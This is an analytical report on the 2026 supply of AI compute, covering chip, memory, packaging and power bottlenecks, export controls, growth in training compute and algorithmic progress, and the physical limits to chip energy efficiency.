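Logic wafers became a serious constraint in 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, collected statements from executives in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). In January, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". In March, Broadcom said TSMC's limits had choked the supply chain. But OpenAI's chief operating officer said the same month that the bottleneck was memory.

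One cause was the move from TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which produced most of the AI chips of 2025, to the 3-nanometre generation used for Rubin and Google's TPUv7. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) gives a 3-nanometre capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or about 2 million a year. The roughly 400,000 logic wafers that went into AI chips in 2025 would take up a fifth of that, and twice as many would take up two-fifths. AI chip designers can therefore no longer double their output by taking a little capacity from each of TSMC's other customers. Some of those customers are also hard to displace, because TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing ones such as Apple, even at lower prices, according to CNAS.

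TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 but at or above 100 percent from late that year, partly because the company postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both processes and packaging were still in short supply.

TSMC also has trouble buying machines. Its need for equipment nearly doubled in six months, and its investment for 2026 was heading toward $64 billion (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*). In December, Wei told customers that he had no extra wafers and jokingly blamed the heads of three toolmakers, ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, who were in the room (Shilov 2026, *Remember his face*). Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so TSMC cannot buy them elsewhere.

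Memory was at least as scarce. SK Hynix told investors in October that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting quantities still under negotiation, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Samsung had sold its entire HBM output for 2027 and expected supply to stay tight in 2028 (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

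Memory makers benefit when investors and customers believe that a shortage will last, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Their profits are harder to dispute. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), and it could hardly have earned that much if buyers had an alternative.

SK Hynix also said that some customers were choosing memory stacks with fewer layers so that they could build more AI chips from the same supply. That would make little sense if logic dies were much scarcer than memory, and TSMC would have wafers to spare if memory were much scarcer. Logic dies and memory were probably about equally scarce in 2026, with designers trading one off against the other.

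Packaging came third. CNAS cites SemiAnalysis, which called it "tight but easing", though analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million because of packaging constraints.

Manufacturers have been slow to increase supply because they remember earlier gluts. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three, after repeated cycles of shortage, overbuilding and bankruptcy. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although AI demand was already rising. Wei told investors that building too much would be a "big disaster" for TSMC.

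Building more factories will not raise memory output in proportion. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and Samsung expects its next two generations of HBM to have larger dies and more layers of wiring. Memory density has also barely improved in the past decade, which is one way the slowdown of Moore's Law directly limits the supply of AI chips.

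### Electricity and buildings

A finished chip needs a building and a power supply before it can run. CNAS found that power for data centres was the most common limit on AI companies' expansion in 2024 and 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding about packaging and memory, because those components limited how many chips the industry could make, while power limited how many a given company could run.

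The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at their rated power. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, according to Epoch AI, so running all of the chips would take about 20 gigawatts. At that ratio, a data centre with a one-gigawatt supply has about 500 megawatts for its chips, enough for about 450,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s.

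The computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, while operations per watt at 8 bits have lately improved by only about 17 percent a year. Each year's new chips therefore need about 2.1 times as much electrical power as the previous year's (2.5 / 1.17 ≈ 2.1). Cloud companies seem to be keeping up, since SK Hynix's finance chief expects the power capacity they have secured to more than double in 2027.

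Construction has been fast too, with a gigawatt-scale data centre taking about two years. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The record was 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that it has doubled about every seven months since. The next large step may be slower, as Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be a doubling every eleven months.

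Timing causes much of the difficulty, because companies have to start a data centre about two years before they need it, without knowing how many chips they will get. In March 2026 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the cost of renting a gigawatt of computing power at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that rate, the owner forgoes about $1 billion a month if the chips arrive before the electricity, or if the building is ready before the chips. A company that expects to run short of electricity will also order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

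By 2026 chips had become harder to get than power for most large buyers. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, even though much better chips were on sale. Because the rent includes electricity, a shortage of either chips or power could have raised it.

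Stronger evidence comes from Meta, which decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. If electricity had been its tightest limit, it would have wanted to replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt.

### How export controls divide the supply

US export controls affect who gets the chips. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The government tightened them in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's slowed-down H20 in April 2025, and relaxed them later that year.

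Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the rules left a 23.6-fold gap in performance between the best controlled GPU and the best uncontrolled one. Allowing sales of the H200 cuts the gap to 3.54-fold. The gap will widen again as Rubin replaces Blackwell Ultra, because at 8 bits Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as the H200.

Permission to sell H200s to China has not led to large sales. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules stalled exports, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had set aside for H200s to its Rubin chips. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, because chips for both markets need the same wafers, memory and packaging. A million H200s use as much high-bandwidth memory as 490,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which have the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. However, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Selling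 those would use no new capacity, though American companies could have bought them instead.

The United States and its allies also control the export of HBM and chipmaking machines, which holds back China's production. Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new rules closed that market. Huawei has to use a separate manufacturing chain, and its chips made up about 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

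Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total supply, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China.

These shares count chips by location, so they leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

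## How hardware supply limits the compute for training

To train a model, a developer occupies part of the world's supply of AI chips for a few weeks or months. The training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × training time

Huang's Law concerns only a chip's peak speed. The number of chips depends on the developer's budget and on how many the factories can make, the share of peak speed achieved in training depends largely on software, and the developer chooses the training time.

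### One run in operations and dollars

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At 16 bits each GPU peaks at 2,500 trillion operations a second, and Hu's test runs on Blackwell achieved 36 percent of that, or 900 trillion:

15,000 × 2,500 trillion × 0.36 × 7.8 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

To find the cost, start from the rent. In 2026 a gigawatt of computing power cost $10 billion to $13 billion a year, and a gigawatt runs about 450,000 of these GPUs. That is roughly $3 per GPU per hour, so a dollar buys 20 minutes on one GPU, enough for about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations. The run takes 32.4 million GPU-hours and costs about $97 million. The same total can therefore be written with two quantities instead of four:

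training compute = spending × operations per dollar

$97 million × 1.08 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The shorter form is better for tracking growth over many years, because faster chips usually cost more. A GPU that is twice as fast and twice as expensive to rent doubles the peak speed but leaves operations per dollar unchanged. The $97 million covers only the final training run, not staff, data or earlier experiments.

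### Training compute since 1952

For most of the history of AI, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's Law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, with a range of 17 to 29, and rose from about 30,000 operations in 1952 to 200 trillion in 2010. Cheaper computers alone could have produced roughly this growth, so researchers' budgets for a single system probably rose very little.

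After about 2010, as neural networks with many layers became popular, training compute doubled every 4 to 9 months. In late 2015 a separate group of models appeared, starting with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Large companies trained these models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute within this group doubled more slowly, about every 10 months, but that estimate rests on only 16 models. Sevilla and colleagues are also not confident that the two groups are distinct.

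If the largest models form a separate group with its own trend, that would explain why earlier researchers disagreed so widely. Amodei and Hernandez, using 15 systems from 2012 to 2018, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. A line from the small models of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero is steeper than the trend in either group, while a line starting at AlphaGo Zero is flatter.

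Epoch AI has continued the series since then.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All milestone systems | 21 months | 1.5 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Milestone systems of regular scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale models | 9.9 months | 2.3 |
| Since 2010 | Notable models | 5.6 months | 4.4 |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5 |

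Frontier models here are those that ranked among the five largest by training compute at release. The fivefold rate has a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six, and Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year under several other definitions of the frontier. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is five times as many as the run in the example above.

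### How much of the growth came from hardware

The cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost gives the growth in operations per dollar:

5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43

Each dollar spent on using compute therefore bought about 43 percent more operations each year. This is close to the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured for purchases of AI chips since 2023, and to the 41 percent a year in the longer series from MIT.

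Growth factors multiply, so the way to split them into shares is to take logarithms:

ln 1.43 / ln 5 = 0.22, and ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 0.78

More computing power per dollar accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly finds that the largest driver since 2018 has probably been the number of chips in a training cluster, with longer runs and better chips also contributing. Longer runs count as spending in the first estimate because the developer pays for every hour.

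This arithmetic divides up the growth but does not show what would have happened without better chips. Gains of 1.43-fold a year compound to about 6-fold over five years, so without them the $97 million run would have cost about $580 million. Fewer developers would have paid that, and spending might also have grown more slowly.

### If spending stopped growing

With a fixed budget, training compute can grow only as fast as operations per dollar. A tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln g years, where g is the annual growth factor.

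| What happens | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps its trend since 2020 | 400% | 17 months |
| Flat spending, high end of the price-performance estimate | 66% | 4.5 years |
| Flat spending, best estimate | 49% | 5.8 years |
| Flat spending, low end | 36% | 7.5 years |
| Flat spending, 8-bit numbers throughout | about 30% | about 9 years |

The last row compares average purchases in early 2023 and late 2025. It excludes the gain from 4-bit arithmetic, which is much smaller in training than on a specification sheet.

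A developer who rents GPUs may not get even these gains when chips are scarce. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so a dollar bought about 23 percent fewer operations on the same GPU.

The world's stock of AI chips would keep growing for some time after spending levelled off, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. If the computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, the stock equals about 1.67 years of sales at the latest rate. With flat spending, 49 percent more computing power per dollar each year and no chips retired, the stock's computing power would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A company could also move chips from other work to its largest training run. A freeze in spending would therefore affect training gradually.

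Spending on compute was still rising fast in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. The financial strain is more visible at the companies that build the data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

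Beyond that point the companies have to borrow or draw on savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Companies set up for the purpose borrow the money, buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt.

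Suppliers carry much of the risk. Broadcom would cover up to $29 billion of losses if Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs. Most of the debt with this protection pays 5.75 percent interest, and the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for 2026, but the evidence comes from a period when Anthropic's revenue was multiplying, and lenders could quickly become less willing if growth slowed.

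### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more compute from the same chips by training longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for frontier runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If total training compute has grown fivefold a year, the remaining factor of about two must have come from longer runs and better use of each chip.

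Runs cannot keep doubling in length, because a long run uses old hardware. Suppose a model has to be finished by a fixed date, and the computing power a developer can assemble grows at a continuous rate r. Starting T years before the deadline gives a total proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

If a training run must end by a fixed date, the compute it can use is proportional to T × e^(−rT), where T is its length in years and r is the continuous annual growth rate of available computing power. The first factor is the length of the run, and the second is the penalty for starting earlier, with older and fewer chips. The product is largest when T = 1/r. If computing power grows 2.4-fold a year, r is ln 2.4 = 0.88, so the best length is 1.14 years, or about 14 months. If training methods also improve threefold a year, r rises to ln 7.2 = 1.97 and the best length falls to about six months. If runs started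 at 90 days and doubled in length every year, they would reach six months after one year and pass 14 months early in the third year.

Developers can ease this limit by adding chips partway through or by continuing to train an existing model with newer methods. But they gain less and less from extra time, and once those gains run out, training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of it.

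### One run's share of the supply

If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. The share is still small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, assuming that installation takes a quarter of a year. In 90 days, at 36 percent of their 16-bit peak, these could do

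16 million × 1,000 trillion × 0.36 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁸ operations

Grok 4's training run used about 1.1 percent of that. Six and a half doublings would raise the share to 100 percent, but no developer has all the world's chips, and none can stop serving customers to train a model. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the running total at the end of 2025. That year it split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), including training. In 2024, most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The last row below assumes that final runs get a third of the R&D compute.

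| Compute available for the largest run | Share of the world's running AI compute | Years until a run that doubles its share reaches this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip in the world | 100% | 6.5 |
| All of OpenAI's | 11% | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| A third of OpenAI's R&D compute | 1.8% | 0.7 |

On these assumptions, unless the developer's share of the supply rises, continuing the fivefold trend would take computing power it needs for other work within a year or two. Training also increasingly competes with serving users for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing by a factor of three to four a year, while demand for tokens is growing by a factor of about ten.

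### The leading developers' share

The largest developers have been raising their share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI disclosed that the electrical capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. It rose about 17-fold in those two years, or fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

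| Developer, end of 2025 | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% |

If installing chips takes two quarters instead of one, only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers used about half of them. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses some for cloud customers.

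In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year, while the world's total grows threefold. Their share rises by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. The table below applies the same method to the estimates for the end of 2025, with slower growth in the world total in the last column.

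| Starting group | Time to reach 80% if the world total triples each year | Time if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (18%) | about 5 years | about 3 years |
| All five developers (38%) | about 2.5 years | about 1.5 years |

The second row is less realistic, because there is no good evidence that all five are growing fourfold a year. SpaceXAI has rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, which raises Anthropic's share and lowers SpaceXAI's.

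Once the leading developers use nearly all of the supply, their training compute can grow only as fast as the factories and data centres do. If chips improve 49 percent a year per dollar, fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to raise its spending 4 / 1.49 = 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Two more years of 2.7-fold growth would bring it to about $7 trillion, roughly 7 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. If spending grows more slowly, it still does not expect progress to stop, since chips would keep improving and developers could still train new models with the compute they had.

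### Better algorithms instead of more compute

A developer can also train a better model with the same number of operations by improving the network's design, the data or the training method. This is called algorithmic progress, and it is usually measured as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published in December 2026, algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. The paper reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without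 any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

By the rental prices above, such a run costs about $100 million, or 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It uses as much compute as 37,500 H100s provide in three months, about 3 percent of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. The supply of chips is therefore very unlikely to have kept these runs small. Anthropic needed the rest of its capacity to serve customers, run experiments, produce training data and try out new methods. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

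In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov writes that training Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for an earlier group of Claude models and has now lowered that estimate.

The disclosure also weakens the evidence for the fivefold trend a little, because Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. If estimates were off by the same factor every year, the growth rate would not change. But if they were accurate in 2020 and four times too high five years later, the true growth would have been 5 / 4^(1/5) = 3.8-fold a year, which is still far faster than chips improve. A model's exact training compute also has legal consequences, because laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models they regulate.

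In Anthropic's data, models also improved without any change in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released from June 2024 to February 2025 had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. That stage also takes compute, so the improvement still depended on hardware.

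OpenAI's pretraining has improved faster than hardware could explain. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount, which is roughly true over a short range, compute would have had to grow about 90,000-fold a year instead of fivefold to produce the faster fall. Better methods or better data must account for nearly all of the change. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own software code, so training on more code like it could produce part of the fall. According to 机器之心, the capabilities index did not speed up by nearly as much.

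Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied the cost of running models rather than training them, and found that the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This gave an estimate of about threefold a year for algorithmic progress.

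"Effective" compute is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result. Its growth is the growth in actual compute multiplied by algorithmic progress.

| | Effective compute, growth factor per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, methods improve 3-fold | 4.5 | 18 months |
| Flat spending, methods improve 6-fold | 8.9 | 13 months |
| Recent growth in compute, methods improve 3-fold | 15 | 10 months |
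| Recent growth in compute, methods improve 6-fold | 30 | 8 months |

A freeze on spending slows growth much less when algorithmic progress is counted along with actual compute. With the freeze, a tenfold increase takes 18 months instead of 10, compared with 5.8 years instead of 17 months for actual compute alone. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress supplies 41 percent of recent growth at the lower estimate and 53 percent at the higher one, so Kaplan's word "dominated" fits only the higher estimate.

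The first two rows are probably too optimistic, because they assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate while compute grew more slowly. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a company's R&D compute grew 1.49-fold in a year instead of fourfold, it would end the year with 37 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. With the same labour, software progress would be 0.37^0.45 = 0.64 times as fast, and 0.41 times as fast after a second such year. AI systems that do research could compensate by adding labour, but the formula implies that offsetting the first year alone would take more than twice as much labour.

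Some improvements also give most of their benefit only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a network design that saves 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If compute and methods had improved together, analysts looking back would attribute the whole fourfold gain to the method, although the developer needed the larger run to get it. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small if companies compare methods every few months, at nearly constant scale. It could be much larger in estimates that compare models several years apart.

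## How long the hardware trends can continue

Every time a transistor switches or a wire changes voltage, some electrical energy turns into heat. Physics sets a minimum for that energy, so the number of operations per joule cannot keep rising forever. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far current chips are from that minimum. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors.

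### The least energy a switch can use

The lowest conceivable figure is the Landauer limit, after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip makes no difference to their result.) A logic gate in a modern processor uses at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 30,000 times as much.

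No practical switch can get close to the Landauer limit, because the random motion of electrons would keep flipping its bits. The chance that an electron randomly crosses an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch on each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. With a barrier of 44 kT, about one switch would fail every second. With a barrier of 60 kT, about one would fail every three months, but each switch would take 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, almost 90 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

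They then estimate how many transistors must switch for one operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is about 30. Control circuits and other overheads could raise this to 3,000.

### The energy needed to move a bit

Moving data usually takes more energy than calculating with it.

| Action in a modern processor | Energy (picojoules) |
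|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 |

A circuit sends a signal by charging a wire. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length, its capacitance per metre and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007, because it depends more on the wire's proportions and insulation than on its size. The remaining ways to use less energy are to shorten the wires and lower the voltage. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy twelvefold, but the circuit would run much more slowly.

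The middle of each of the paper's ranges gives these energies per 4-bit operation, in joules:

switching: 300 switches × 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

wires: 300 wires × 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads × 0.06 volts² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷

Together, the switches and wires use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, which gives nearly 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Their estimate is lower because a high energy value for either the switches or the wires dominates the sum.

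### Converting the remaining gain into years

The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To convert the 4-bit limit to 16-bit operations, Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, since the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. That puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

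| Growth in operations per watt | 40-fold | 207-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% a year (MIT, fastest GPUs since 2007) | 8 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 29% a year (Epoch AI, leading AI chips) | 14 years | 21 years | 27 years |
| 17% a year (H100 to Blackwell Ultra, same precision) | 23 years | 34 years | 44 years |

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, the central estimate is that these gains will end in 2034, 2043 or 2056, depending on which trend is used. The 2034 date is the least likely because it comes from the MIT trend, which includes the one-time gain from matrix units. Progress would probably slow well before chips reached the limit.

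For newer chips, the distance to the limit depends on the precision. Blackwell Ultra is about 130-fold short of the limit at 16 bits but 350-fold short at 4 bits, because a real chip gains much less from shorter numbers than the assumed factor of 16. Nvidia's small experimental chip, at 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, is only 49-fold short. Engineers have therefore shown in the laboratory that part of the remaining gain is achievable, at least at low clock speeds.

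The estimate is optimistic about memory because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Reading one 4-bit number from external memory now takes about 20 picojoules. A chip at the limit could do almost 100,000 operations with that energy, so unless memory improves as well, it would have to use each number that many times before arithmetic took as much energy as reading.

The limit also affects cost. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, the cost of an operation would fall only elevenfold, and any further reduction would require better efficiency or cheaper electricity. Reversible circuits, which recover the energy stored in each switch instead of turning it into heat, could in principle get past the limit. Ho and colleagues leave them out because the hardware would need a fundamental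 redesign.

### The accelerator wall

Improvements in chip design may run out before transistors reach their physical limits. A specialised chip, or accelerator, is efficient because it leaves out whatever its task does not need, and at some point there is little left to remove. In *The accelerator wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) measured how much of the gains in such chips came from better design and how much from better transistors. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip of a given size, power, clock speed and process node should be able to do. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain the model predicted, which left the part that came from design.

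Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, where chips compute one fixed function over and over. Between 2012 and 2016, the speed of specialised mining chips per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. For GPUs rendering video games, design contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.6 over several generations. For neural networks on FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure), it contributed a factor of up to six, but engineers had been working on that problem for only four years.

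Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected the gains left for each task if manufacturing stopped at 5 nanometres, the last node on the industry's roadmap at the time. They assumed diminishing returns from extra transistors for the low figures, but not for the high ones.

| Task | Speed gain up to the study | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64 | 3 to 130 | 1.2 to 14 |
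| Graphics on GPUs | 16 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 22.5 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining | 600 | 2 to 20 | 1.4 to 5 |

AI chips have done far better than the projections in the two closest rows. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose about fiftyfold from the P100, made at 16 nanometres, to the H100, made on a version of the 5-nanometre process. But the study had no projection for neural networks on GPUs. It also found that moving a task to a new kind of chip brings a large, one-time gain, which fairly describes what matrix units did for GPUs. The physical part of the model has held up very well. It predicted that the largest 5-nanometre chips would have about 100 billion transistors, and each B200 die has 104 billion.

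Since the H100, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic has grown no faster than their number of transistors, a sign that design improvements are no longer adding to it. At 8 bits, design has still roughly doubled the gain from the extra transistors, though Nvidia achieved part of that by favouring 8-bit arithmetic over other formats.

A post by SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, describes two reasons for diminishing returns. Designers can improve little on a fixed task with a simple implementation, and speeding up a task mainly by adding parallel units requires more transistors. Both reasons apply to matrix multiplication, but they apply less to AI as a whole because developers keep changing the networks, which gives chip designers new steps to speed up.

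### Nvidia's plans after Rubin

Nvidia's next products are Rubin Ultra and then Feynman. In March 2025, Huang said Rubin Ultra was planned for 2027 and would have four processor dies in one package, with a 4-bit speed of 100 petaFLOP/s. That speed is twice the 50 petaFLOP/s Nvidia advertises for Rubin, which has two dies, so the whole gain would come from using twice as much silicon.

Kyber, the rack for Rubin Ultra, may be late. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites an estimate by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which blamed problems with a large circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia had also reportedly dropped a temporary replacement after customers objected. Nine days later, Huang said the company's roadmap was intact but did not address the rumours about Kyber, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov,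 2026). A late rack would limit how many GPUs can work closely together on one model, though it would not make each GPU slower.

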